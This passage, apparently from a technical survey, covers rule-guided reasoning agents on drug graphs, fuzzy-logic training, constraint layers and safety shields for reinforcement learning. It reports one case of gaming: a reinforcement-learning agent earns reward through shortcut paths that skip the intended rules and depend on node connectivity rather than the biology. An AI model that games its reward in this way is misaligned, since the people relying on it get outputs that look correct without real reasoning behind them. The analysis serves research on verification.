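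The rules are a soft constraint, since a correct path that follows no rule still earns a reward of 1. If λ is 5 and the rule's weight is 0.5, a correct path that follows the rule earns 3.5. A type of path that follows no rule has a higher average reward if it is correct more than 3.5 times as often.

This seems to have happened. The agent mostly used a different chain, which infers that two drugs sharing one effect probably share another. This often leads to a correct process, but it doesn't explain how the drug works, and it is useless for a new drug with no known effects. DeLong and colleagues suspected that the agent was avoiding the links between proteins, which make up 90% of the graph and in which it easily got lost. They tested this by swapping links at random while keeping each node's number of links the same. The scores hardly changed, so the predictions depended largely on how many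 links each node had and very little on the biology.

An earlier system, PoLo, shows that a readable path can mislead. The path it used most often, based on shared side effects, was one of its designers' rules, and the designers took this as evidence that the rules guided the agent. But when DeLong and colleagues removed that rule and retrained the system, it still used the path most often and scored about as well.

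They corrected their own system by thinning out the links between the best-connected proteins until 10,000 of about 87,000 remained, and by changing how the system learns rule weights. A rule now gains weight when successful walks contain two-step pieces of it, even if no walk follows all of it. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on the thinned graph, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

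| System | All predictions | Only predictions that follow a rule |
|---|---|---|
| MINERVA, an agent without rules | 0.450 | 0.137 |
| PoLo, fixed weights | 0.387 | 0.198 |
| MARS, weights from complete rules | 0.433 | 0.229 |
| MARS, weights from two-step pieces | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Counting the paths that follow rules, no network | – | 0.508 |

When the researchers repeated the random swap on the thinned graph, the corrected system's scores dropped sharply, as they should. The system also found the documented mechanism for all 33 drug–process pairs that had one. But thinning the graph made the test easier, because it removed pairs that were no longer connected by a short directed path. A control with a smaller test set showed that the size of the set didn't explain the improvement, but it didn't show that the remaining pairs were equally difficult.

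Models can also score well on other drug data by favoring well-connected nodes. In *KG-bench*, a comparison of graph neural networks for finding new uses for drugs, one network given only the nodes' links scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Nodes in the correct pairs had 58 links on average, compared with about 15 for those in the other pairs. But favoring well-connected nodes isn't always a mistake. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* notes that some proteins, such as p53, have many links because they are central to whether a cell survives. It recommends the same kind of random swap to tell when the preference is a mistake.

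A hard constraint that discards every path that follows no rule would have prevented the agent's detour. Counting only the paths that follow a rule applies this constraint without a neural network, and it scores close to the corrected agent (0.508 against 0.535). The constraint still can't guarantee the right mechanism, because several paths that follow the rules may connect a drug to the same process, and the drug may not act through all of them in the body.

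## Fuzzy logic: what is lost when hard rules are softened

The rules in the drug graph were soft because an agent that ignored them only missed a bonus. Fuzzy logic instead softens a rule by changing what "and", "or" and "not" compute. Every statement gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and a formula combines these degrees into a score for the whole rule.

The main reason to soften rules is to train by gradient descent, which needs a slope that a true-or-false rule doesn't have. The probabilistic sum from the first section also provides a slope, but compiling the rules for it can produce a circuit of exponential size. A fuzzy formula needs no compilation. According to a survey by Marra and colleagues, the size of a fuzzy training loss grows only linearly with the size of the rules once their variables are replaced with particular objects. However, the softened rules no longer mean exactly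 what the original rules did.

### Three versions of the connectives

In the table, a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B.

| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | min(a, b) | max(0, a + b − 1) | a · b |
| A or B | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) | a + b − a · b |
| not A | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| if A then B | max(1 − a, b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 − a + a · b |

All three versions agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but they differ for values in between. With "red light" at 0.9 and "pedestrian" at 0.2, "red light or pedestrian" scores 0.9 in the Gödel version, 1 in the Łukasiewicz version and 0.92 in the product version. The product version's 0.92 is also the probability of a stop in the first section.

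In the bottom row, "if A then B" means "not A, or B". A common alternative for the product version equals 1 if b ≥ a, and b/a otherwise.

### How Logic Tensor Networks learn from rules

The best-known system of this kind is Logic Tensor Networks, described in full in the paper of the same name (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez et al., 2020).

1. Every object becomes an array of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Every property or relation becomes a function, usually a neural network, that turns objects into a degree of truth. One network might compute "shows a pedestrian".
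2. The designer writes rules such as "for every image, if it shows a pedestrian, the car stops". Labelled examples enter in the same form, as statements that ought to be true.
3. The system scores each rule on each object with fuzzy connectives and combines the scores.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the networks so that the formulas as a whole become as true as possible.

*sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026), an extension to sequences and graphs, describes this as recasting learning as "maximum satisfiability". It lists uses in image interpretation, recommendation and medical decision support.

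The third step needs a fuzzy "for all". *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives this formula, in which u₁, …, uₙ are the scores of the rule on n objects:

for all = 1 − ((1/n) · Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p)^(1/p).

The designer chooses p, which must be at least 1 and controls how strict the formula is. Suppose a rule holds completely for nine images and fails completely for the tenth. In ordinary logic, the "for all" statement is false, but the formula scores it 0.90 with p = 1, 0.68 with p = 2 and 0.21 with p = 10. A low p keeps a few mislabelled images from dominating training, but it also allows a rule to score 0.90 when one image violates it completely.

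Badreddine and colleagues use "grounding" to mean assigning numbers and networks to symbols. This gives every symbol a computation, but the network named "pedestrian" may still respond to something other than pedestrians. The rules are also only soft constraints. Marra and colleagues write that a network trained this way stores the rules implicitly in its weights, which "leads to a loss of control and interpretability". Logic Tensor Networks in their usual form don't guarantee that outputs satisfy the rules, although CCN+ does so by using fuzzy values in a layer that always enforces them.

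### Satisfied without making a choice

A traffic light shows exactly one of its colours. For two colours, the rule is "A or B, and not both". If both have a degree of 0.5, the Łukasiewicz version computes:

- A or B: min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1
- A and B: max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, so "not both" is 1
- the whole rule: max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1

The rule is completely true, even though the network has chosen neither colour. Any two degrees that add up to 1 also make it completely true. With three colours, a third each is enough, because the three degrees add up to 1 and no two of them add up to more than 1.

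A person who reads these concepts learns nothing about the light. The rule also fails to constrain what the system does. If the system turns degrees into decisions with a threshold of one half, all three colours are off, which breaks the rule that scored 1.

If the two values were independent probabilities, the chance of exactly one colour would be 0.5, and the semantic loss would be −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Its slope is also zero at this point, but the slightest difference between the two values would make the loss push them further apart. The Łukasiewicz score is already at its maximum, so under that score the rule itself does not push the values apart.

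*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in a hybrid of fuzzy and probabilistic logic. Models that had to judge whether 4-by-4 Sudoku boards were valid tended to settle on equal scores for all digits, whatever the image showed.

### Same meaning, different score

In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as "A". If A has a truth degree of 0.5, "A and A" also has a degree of 0.5 in Gödel fuzzy logic, but 0.25 in product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz logic.

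Long specifications often repeat a condition, even though nobody would write "A and A" on purpose. Rewriting the driving rule as "red light, or else no red light and a pedestrian", as in the first section, leaves the probability of a stop at 0.92. With the same inputs, it lowers the product score from 0.92 to 0.902 and the Łukasiewicz score from 1 to 0.9.

Softening can also cause problems with rules that are always true. "The light is red or not red" is true whatever colour the light is, but when "red" has a degree of 0.5, the rule scores 0.5 in the Gödel version, 1 in the Łukasiewicz version and 0.75 in the product version. The product score is 1 − a + a², where a is the degree of "red", and it rises as a moves away from 0.5 in either direction. Training on this rule in the product version would push a "red" of 0.6 towards 1 and a "red" of 0.4 towards 0, making the network more confident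 even though the rule contains no information about the light.

In *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) measured how well several logical laws survive relaxation. They averaged each law's score over all possible degrees of truth of its parts, so a law that survives scores 1.

| Law | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product | Product with b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
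| P or not P | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| P if and only if not not P | 0.75 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| P if and only if (P and P) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The Łukasiewicz version preserves the most laws. The Gödel version scores only 0.75 in the last row, even though its "P and P" always equals P, because its "if P then P" is not always fully true.

This means that a score depends on how the rule is worded. Under the product, a score of 0.25 could come from a single condition satisfied to 0.25, or from a condition satisfied to 0.5 and written twice. The wording also changes how strongly a rule influences training. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the product score, writing a condition twice doubles its weight, since −log(a · a) = −2 log a. An engineer could therefore change the system's priorities just by removing repeated conditions from the specification.

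### Gradients that vanish or reach only one input

Suppose an image is labeled "stop", and the network gives "red light" a value of 0.31 and "pedestrian" 0.30. The Gödel "or" takes the larger value, so training corrects only the value for "red light". Reinforcing only the concept that happens to be slightly ahead could easily strengthen a reasoning shortcut.

The Łukasiewicz "and" is flat over a large range of inputs. For two conditions, its value is 0 whenever their degrees add up to 1 or less, and small changes then make no difference. It becomes stricter with more conditions. Ten conditions with a degree of 0.9 each get a combined score of 10 × 0.9 − 9 = 0, compared with 0.35 in the product version and 0.9 in the Gödel version. An untrained digit classifier gives each digit about 0.1, so "the first image is a 3 and the second is a 5" scores 0, and the network gets no gradient from the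 rule. A rule can therefore be badly violated without having any influence on training.

The product version does better because the derivative of a · b with respect to a is b, which is zero only if b is zero. Products of many terms still shrink quickly, and Badreddine and colleagues adjusted their product version to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding.

A theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas shows that no choice of "and" can avoid all of these problems. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) start from this theorem in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. Ideally, "A and A" would equal A, the grouping of conditions would not matter, and every input would affect the result smoothly, so that each one receives a gradient. No operation on numbers has all three properties. The Gödel version lacks the third, and the product version lacks the first. The failures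 over equivalent formulas and over gradients are therefore partly a trade-off, which better engineering can shift but not remove.

### Rules that never apply

The rule "If there is a pedestrian, the car stops" is true whenever there is no pedestrian, so a network can satisfy it by never predicting one.

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, use an example that shows how training might lead there. A network looks at a picture with two objects, and a rule says that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) compares implications by two derivatives, one for making the conclusion truer and one for making the condition falser. For the product implication, the first equals the degree of the condition, and the second equals 1 minus the degree of the conclusion.

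| | Object 2 as part of object 1 | Object 1 as part of object 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: a chair and its part | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 |
| Conclusion: cushion or armrest | 0.55 | 0.0975 |
| Push to make the conclusion truer | 0.855 | 0.004 |
| Push to make the condition falser | 0.45 | 0.90 |

In the first column, the rule mostly raises the score for "cushion", as its author intended. In the second, its effect is almost entirely to lower the score for the condition. That is correct for this pair, since object 1 is not part of object 2. But most pairs of objects in most pictures are like the second column, so over a whole dataset the rule mainly trains the network to give the condition a low score.

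Takemura and Inoue tested this with handwritten digits. They removed all labels from the 6s and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it shows a 6. The table gives average percentages over ten runs. A network that learned the rule as intended would score low in the first column and high in the second.

| System | Upside-down 6s not called "9" | 6s recognised | All digits correct |
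|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 88.4 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6 | 7.8 | 60.5 |
| Semantic loss | 100 | 0.0 | 76.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 | 87.2 |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 77.7 | 92.3 | 96.7 |

Without any rule, the plain network correctly classified about two thirds of the upside-down 6s as 9s. Logic Tensor Networks almost never did. They satisfied the rule by unlearning something they had learned from the labelled 9s, and their overall accuracy fell by 28 points.

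The semantic loss and DeepProbLog are probabilistic, yet they failed in the same way, so fuzzy logic is not the only cause. If P and Q are independent and have probabilities p and q, the probability of "not P, or Q" is 1 − p + p · q, which is exactly the product implication. Takemura and Inoue attribute their own success to forcing outputs close to 0 or 1. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepStochLog succeeded with probabilities, and NeurASP, which also ties each output to one logical statement, recognised none of the 6s. When the 9s were the unlabelled digit, the matrix method recognised only 65.6% of them.

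A hard constraint doesn't prevent this, because the car satisfies it if "pedestrian" is never true. The remedy from the game with the door and the button was to block the gradient to the condition, but that requires the designer to know which half of the rule to trust.

### What the comparisons found

Early comparisons suggested that preserving the laws of logic conflicts with learning well. When van Krieken and colleagues trained digit classifiers with few labels, the largest gains came from combinations of connectives that do not obey the usual logical laws. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends the product "or" and the product implication from the table above, but had to combine connectives from different families.

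Medina Grespan and colleagues trained one network to read digits and two more to predict the last digit of the sum and of the product of two images. Only the first network had labels. The other two learned from 5,000 unlabelled pairs and a rule that their answers had to agree with the digits. With 1,000 labelled digits, the average accuracy of the two arithmetic networks was 75.9% for the Łukasiewicz version, 76.9% for the product version, 87.3% for the Gödel version and 88.0% for the product version with b/a. With 25,000 labels, the Łukasiewicz version reached only 82.3%, while the others scored between 90% and 92%. The Łukasiewicz version had preserved the most laws but was the least accurate. It and the Gödel version also needed extra assumptions to train stably.

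Such comparisons can be unfair if each logic comes with its own software. Derkinderen and colleagues therefore built DeepLog, in which changing the logic takes only a few lines of code. It can also apply the same rules either in a layer that stays active after training or only in the training loss. The table gives medians over ten runs. Scores for the sums are the percentage correct. The Sudoku task is again to judge 4-by-4 boards, and a system that has learned nothing scores about 50.

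| Logic | One-digit sums: layer | loss | Four-digit sums: layer | loss | Sudoku: layer | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 97.9 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 52.7 |
| Product | 97.9 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 52.3 |
| Gödel | 64.2 | 97.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 58.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 |

A plain network scored 97.5, 0.0 and 52.7 on the three tasks, so adding rules to the loss hardly helped. Whether the rules were in the loss or in a layer mattered more than whether they used probabilities or the product version. With rules in the loss, the network has to learn to add as well as to read, while the layer does the adding for it. Derkinderen and colleagues didn't tune the weight of the loss, and they present the experiments mainly as a demonstration of the software.

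They blame vanishing derivatives for the poor results of the Gödel and Łukasiewicz layers. But Takemura and Inoue, using a different training set-up for digit addition, got 82.9% of digits right with the Gödel version, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 91.7% with the product. The product still came first, but vanishing derivatives evidently don't lead to poor results in every implementation.

Flinkow and colleagues asked the harder question of whether one can prove that a trained network obeys its rule. Their main rule for handwritten digits requires the correct digit to keep the highest score under any alteration of the image that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount. During training, a program searches for alterations that break the rule. Afterwards, the researchers tested each network with a similar search and with a verifier, a program that either proves the rule holds for an image or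 finds a violation.

Their own logic, quantitative linear logic, doesn't use degrees between 0 and 1. It gives every statement a loss that can be any number, where lower means truer. "A and B" is

(1/p) · log(e^(p·a) + e^(p·b)),

a smooth version of taking the larger loss. With p = 5 and losses of 1 and 0.8, the two inputs receive 73% and 27% of the gradient. The worse violation gets more attention, but neither input is ignored. By the theorem above, "A and A" can't equal A here, but the difference is always log 2/p, or about 0.14.

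| Logic used in training | Digits correct, % | Attack found no violation, % | Rule proved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Signal temporal logic | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| DL2, designed for deep learning | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 |
| Quantitative linear logic | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 |

The fuzzy versions had the best results under the attack but the worst when the verifier checked them. The verifier found violations for nearly all of their images, including most of those that had survived the attack, and left less than 1% undecided. The attack probably missed these violations because fuzzy losses become flat as soon as the rule holds, so a search that follows the slope has no direction to move in. An engineer who relied on the attack would have believed that the rule held for more than nine images in ten.

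The new logic's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Its 46.0% result varied by 23 points across five runs, and the researchers call their experiments "purely demonstrative". They also couldn't separate the effect of the connectives from the effect of the wider range of values. In a second task, a network reads a die and must report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. The verifier proved the rule for 14.7% of images with the new logic, between 2.9% and 5.9% with fuzzy logics, and 6.2% with no logic. All the logics impose soft constraints, and their results are far below the 100% that a hard constraint gives.

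### What speaks for fuzzy logic

In practice, the product version avoids many of these failures because its result is often close to the actual probability. In the digit example where the images showed a 0 and a 1, the two ways of reaching the sum had probabilities of 0.48 and 0.02, which total 0.50. The product "or" gives 0.48 + 0.02 − 0.48 × 0.02, or about 0.49. It is slightly off because it treats the two cases as independent when they exclude each other, and this error can add up over many steps. When Derkinderen and colleagues rewrote addition as a chain of carries, the product version failed to find the best solution in two of ten runs with four-digit numbers.

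Fuzzy logic needs less computation, which helps when the rules are hard to compile, but this advantage isn't evident on small benchmarks. On the 4-by-4 Sudokus, training took 54 seconds with probabilities, 44 with the Gödel version of fuzzy logic and 115 with the product version. The reduced computation matters for larger sets of rules, such as those of 9-by-9 Sudoku.

Fuzzy training can also perform better on the final task, as Logic Tensor Networks did against DeepProbLog under the emergency rule in the synthetic street scenes. Newer connectives may improve results further. Van Krieken and colleagues designed a family of implications to correct the imbalance between condition and conclusion, and Rinaldi and Serafini cite an extension of Logic Tensor Networks that uses another family and performed better on several tasks.

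Finally, some concepts are matters of degree. Researchers originally developed fuzzy logic for vague terms such as "tall", where 0.5 describes the degree to which a person is tall rather than the observer's doubt. Several of the concepts in the knee X-rays are also matters of degree. A joint space, for example, can be slightly or severely narrowed. Forcing a yes or no on such a concept would discard information, and a degree may be more readable.

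In fuzzy logic, the same number usually has to represent both how far a statement is true and how uncertain the system is about it. Badreddine and colleagues describe a formula's value as the system's "degree of confidence in the truth" of the formula, and a network trained on yes-or-no labels will produce intermediate values mostly when its prediction is uncertain. If it outputs "narrowed joint space: 0.5", a radiologist can't tell whether the joint is moderately narrowed or the image is too blurred to judge.

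## Driving requirements and safety shields: rules enforced on detections and actions

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses real driving footage to show how often a detector breaks rules that it has only seen in examples. It sets out 243 requirements for 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Every road user or traffic light in the videos has a box around it, with labels for what it is (the agent), what it is doing and where it is. Most of the requirements (214) exclude a pair of labels. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at the same time. Others link actions to agents, so anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two require every box to have an agent label and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label. There are 41 labels in total, which allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and about five million of these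 satisfy all the requirements.

The researchers ran six of the best detectors of the time. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one requirement, at every confidence threshold set for reporting a label. This may sound worse than it is, because many of the violations were probably missing labels. A box without any labels breaks exactly the two requirements that demand labels, and most predictions broke about two. But all six detectors also reported traffic lights that were red and green at once.

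Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried adding a fuzzy penalty during training, repairing the finished predictions, and doing both together. The table gives the results for one detector, RCGRU. Precision is a detection score out of 100 that counts a label only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

| Addition to the detector | Precision | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.78 | at least 92% |
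| Fuzzy penalty (Łukasiewicz) | 31.78 | hardly fewer |
| Repair with the fewest changes | 30.56 | 0% |
| Repair weighted by reliability | 30.78 | 0% |
| Fuzzy penalty and weighted repair | 31.81 | 0% |

Nearly all of the gain in precision comes from the penalty, and all of the gain in validity comes from the repair. None of the detectors did best with the largest of the three penalty weights.

The repair uses a solver to find a set of labels that satisfies every requirement. Changing as few labels as possible lowered the precision of all six detectors. This policy can drop one confident label to keep two doubtful ones that conflict with it. The weighted repair puts a larger penalty on changing a label that the detector usually gets right and is confident about in this case. It never lowered the precision, though the researchers report the best of nine thresholds, so differences of a few hundredths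 mean little.

### Repairing scores in one pass

A solver is unnecessary for simple rules such as "every cyclist is a road user". In *ROAD-R* the solver took at most about a thousandth of a second per prediction, but finding the best repair is NP-hard in general. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, describe a layer called C-HMCNN that enforces such rules by taking a maximum:

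final score of "road user" = max(its own score, the scores of all its subclasses).

If the network gives "cyclist" 0.7 and "road user" 0.4, the layer raises "road user" to 0.7. At any threshold, a box that counts as a cyclist then also counts as a road user, so validity is 100%. The layer can't verify that the cyclist is real, so if the network labels a signpost "cyclist", the layer adds a second wrong label, "road user".

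An extension called CCN handles rules with several conditions. In one of its examples, an X-ray that shows the abdomen, but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, must show the lower abdomen. If the scores for abdomen, middle abdomen and upper abdomen are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the layer raises the score for lower abdomen to at least min(0.9, 1 − 0.2, 1 − 0.3) = 0.7. The rules must not form a cycle in which a label depends on its own absence.

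CCN can only raise scores, so it can't enforce "not both red and green", which requires lowering one. Suppose "red" has a score of 0.8 and "green" 0.6. A layer that fixes the "red" score first can cap "green" at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the light is classified as red. If it fixes "green" first, "red" drops to 0.4 and the light is classified as green, which also satisfies the rule. In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues extend the approach to any rule that can be written with "and", "or" and "not". They tested it on 19 datasets, including one on driving, and report better results than the same networks without the layer.

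### Training with the layer

An engineer can add such a layer to a finished network or train the network with the layer in place, but training through the layer with an ordinary loss function can push a score in the wrong direction. In an example adapted to traffic from Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, an image shows a pedestrian, so "road user" is true and "cyclist" is false. The network gives "cyclist" 0.3 and "road user" 0.1, and the layer raises "road user" to 0.3. Because this new score is copied from "cyclist", training to increase "road user" pushes "cyclist" up instead, with a gradient of magnitude 1.9, and leaves the network's own score for "road user" alone.

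Their remedy is a loss that lets "road user" take its score from "cyclist" only if the image contains a cyclist. In the example, the loss lowers the "cyclist" score with a strength of 1.4 and raises the "road user" score with a strength of 10.

The comparison used eight datasets about gene functions and a score that is 1 for perfect predictions. Adding the layer after training averaged 0.244, training through the layer with the ordinary loss averaged 0.242, and training with the matching loss averaged 0.264. All three versions satisfy every rule, but only the third learned anything useful from the rules. The Casper layer for routes had a similar problem because its corrections also removed part of the training signal.

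### Shields that plan ahead

An action can make a later violation unavoidable, unlike a label, which describes only one moment. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The shield is a separate program that intervenes only when an action could lead to a violation.

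1. An engineer writes the specification in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic.
2. The engineer also writes a rough model of what can happen after each action.
3. A program treats the two as a game in which the environment makes the worst move that the model allows. It finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever.
4. At each step, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

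Their example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. Once set, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can raise the level from 93 litres to at most 99, but from 94 litres it could reach 100. The 93-litre limit follows from the rules and the model and is not written in the specification.

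The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions in advance, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works with an agent that was trained without a shield. Training under a shield doesn't make it safe to remove the shield later, because even an agent punished for each unsafe choice may keep making them.

This provides strong control without requiring any understanding of the agent. But like the layer for routes, it explains only its own corrections, not the choices it lets through.

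Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system can violate the specification only after the environment has deviated from the model. For example, if a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, a tank at 93 litres could reach 102, and the shield would have permitted it. The proof also assumes that the shield receives the true water level.

### Weighing actions by their estimated safety

In a car, the shield has to rely on uncertain readings from cameras and other sensors. A shield that only accepts or rejects actions has to round these readings to yes or no. If the sensor readings for four squares give fire probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the shield treats only the first square as on fire and counts the last as safe, despite its 40% chance of fire.

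Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probabilities. They adjust the agent's own preferences with the formula

new P(action) = P(action) · P(safe | action) / P(safe),

where P(safe) is the average safety of the agent's choices before the adjustment. In their example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the agent would accelerate or brake with equal probability, and braking is always safe. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22.

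The car is now safer, but it still accelerates towards a likely obstacle more than a fifth of the time. The formula rules out an action completely only if its estimated safety is zero, so it is a hard constraint when danger is certain and a soft one otherwise. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the semantic loss to penalise unsafe behaviour during training.

They tested the shield in three simple games. The agent had to collect stars without stepping into a fire, collect stars while avoiding moving ghosts, or drive around a race track without touching the grass. The noisy sensors were neural networks with over 99% accuracy. The table shows how the probabilistic shield changed the reward and the number of violations during learning.

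| Compared with | Violations: perfect sensors | noisy sensors | Reward: perfect sensors | noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −50.2% | −51.3% | +0.5% | +4.5% |
| A shield that rejects actions | −25.7% | −24.5% | +4.8% | +6.5% |

The probabilistic shield reduced violations without lowering the reward. But about half of the violations remained even with perfect sensors, so sensor errors can't be the main cause. More likely, the rules left out part of how the games work. On the race track, the sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's momentum. The rejecting shield led to 18% more violations there than no shield, even with perfect sensors. Yang and colleagues explain that when the sensors miss something important, the agent has to take some risks to learn.

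Looking further ahead improves results but quickly requires much more computation. In the game with the ghosts, extending the rules from one step to three lowered the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the reward from 0.81 to 0.86, but the circuit compiled from the rules grew from 116 to 8,246 elements. With four steps, it had 373,676 elements, and one evaluation took 27 seconds instead of 0.01. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that exact rules for several steps can be cumbersome to write.

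### A perfect rule and a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians

Suppose a shield perfectly enforces the rule "never drive at a pedestrian". It blocks the car from moving forward whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true. The detector that sets this symbol misses 2% of pedestrians. In a simulation with 10,000 pedestrians, the car's planner would drive at 500 of them without the shield, and the detector misses 200. How much the shield helps depends on whether the planner and the detector fail on the same people:

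| | Unrelated errors | The planner also fails to see everyone the detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous decisions without the shield | 500 | 500 |
| Decisions the shield blocks | 490 | 300 |
| Dangerous decisions that remain | 10 | 200 |
| Violations according to the symbols | 0 | 0 |

The shield makes the car 50 times safer in the first case but only two and a half times safer in the second. Validity and the detector's miss rate are the same in both, so an engineer can't use either to tell which case applies. The second case is a real danger if the planner and the detector share a camera or a network. A detector that reports pedestrians as red lights, as in the ambulance example, would be even worse, because for this rule it misses every pedestrian.

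Better perception is the most direct remedy. Errors on consecutive images are rarely independent, since a person in dark clothes remains hard to see in the next image, so a detector that looks at three images of each pedestrian will usually miss all three more often than the eight times in a million (0.02³) that independence would give. A different type of sensor, such as radar, is more likely to fail on people other than those the camera misses. Engineers can also lower the threshold for reporting a pedestrian, but the car will then brake for shadows too.

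### Wrong and overly strict rules

A rule can be wrong even when perception is perfect. *ROAD-R* deliberately omits the requirement that "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians don't always do so. If a layer enforced this rule, the correct labels for a person crossing elsewhere would violate it. To satisfy the rule, the layer could add a pedestrian crossing that isn't there, or remove the person's "crossing" label, so that the planner receives labels showing nobody crossing the road.

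Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that all the human labels satisfied. This protects against false rules, but because some labels were wrong, it also removed the sensible rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time.

An overly strict rule can bring a car to a standstill. If the car may never cross a solid line, it will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. A rough model of the environment can also make a shield too strict. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model, but with a rough model this can include many harmless actions. For example, the shield forbids opening the water tank's valve at 94 litres even if the actual inflow never exceeds the outflow.

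Rules can also conflict. Suppose a car must always stop for pedestrians and must never stop on a railway crossing. If somebody steps in front of it on the tracks, every action breaks a rule. Solving the game behind the shield reveals such conflicts in advance. This situation counts as lost in the game, so the shield keeps the car away from it. But if the model allows a pedestrian to appear at any moment, the car can stay safe only by never entering a railway crossing. If the car can't avoid a conflict from its starting state, no shield exists for these rules, and the engineer learns this before the car is on the road.

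Layers for numerical outputs such as steering angles usually can't look ahead in this way. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) adds a layer that moves a network's output into the permitted range. For example, if the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, (3, 5) becomes (4, 4). The guarantee assumes that every input has at least one permitted output. Min and Azizan criticise shields because separating learning from enforcement often lowers performance, so they train their network through the layer. They prove that networks with this layer can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. Hard constraints therefore don't have to stop a network from learning the best behaviour, unless the rules wrongly forbid it.

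### Weaker guarantees that may hold

Marra and colleagues concede that full certification is often infeasible and suggest probability bounds, guarantees for single components, and guarantees that apply only under stated conditions.

A probability bound limits how likely a violation is, instead of guaranteeing that it never happens. With a perfect shield and a detector that misses at most 2% of pedestrians, the car drives at a given pedestrian with a probability of at most 2%. Such a bound can be weak. With a 2% miss rate and independent errors, the chance that the detector misses at least one of 100 pedestrians is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The bound also holds only if the detector does as well on the road as in testing. Shields with probabilistic guarantees are an active research topic, for example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

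A conditional guarantee might cover only dry roads, daylight and speeds below 50 kilometres per hour. This makes the assumptions explicit, and engineers can test the detector under exactly these conditions. The car must also detect when the conditions no longer hold. It can measure its speed reliably, but detecting fog again depends on a sensor or a network that can be wrong. According to Marra and colleagues, it is an open question when guarantees for the parts add up to a guarantee for the whole system.

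## Language models with constrained output: correct form and its price

A shield in a car can only be as good as the car's sensors. Rules about the form of a text avoid this problem, because a program can read the text directly. These rules matter for language models because other software often has to process their output. A booking system might accept only JSON, a format that stores data in named fields, and reject a reply with a missing bracket.

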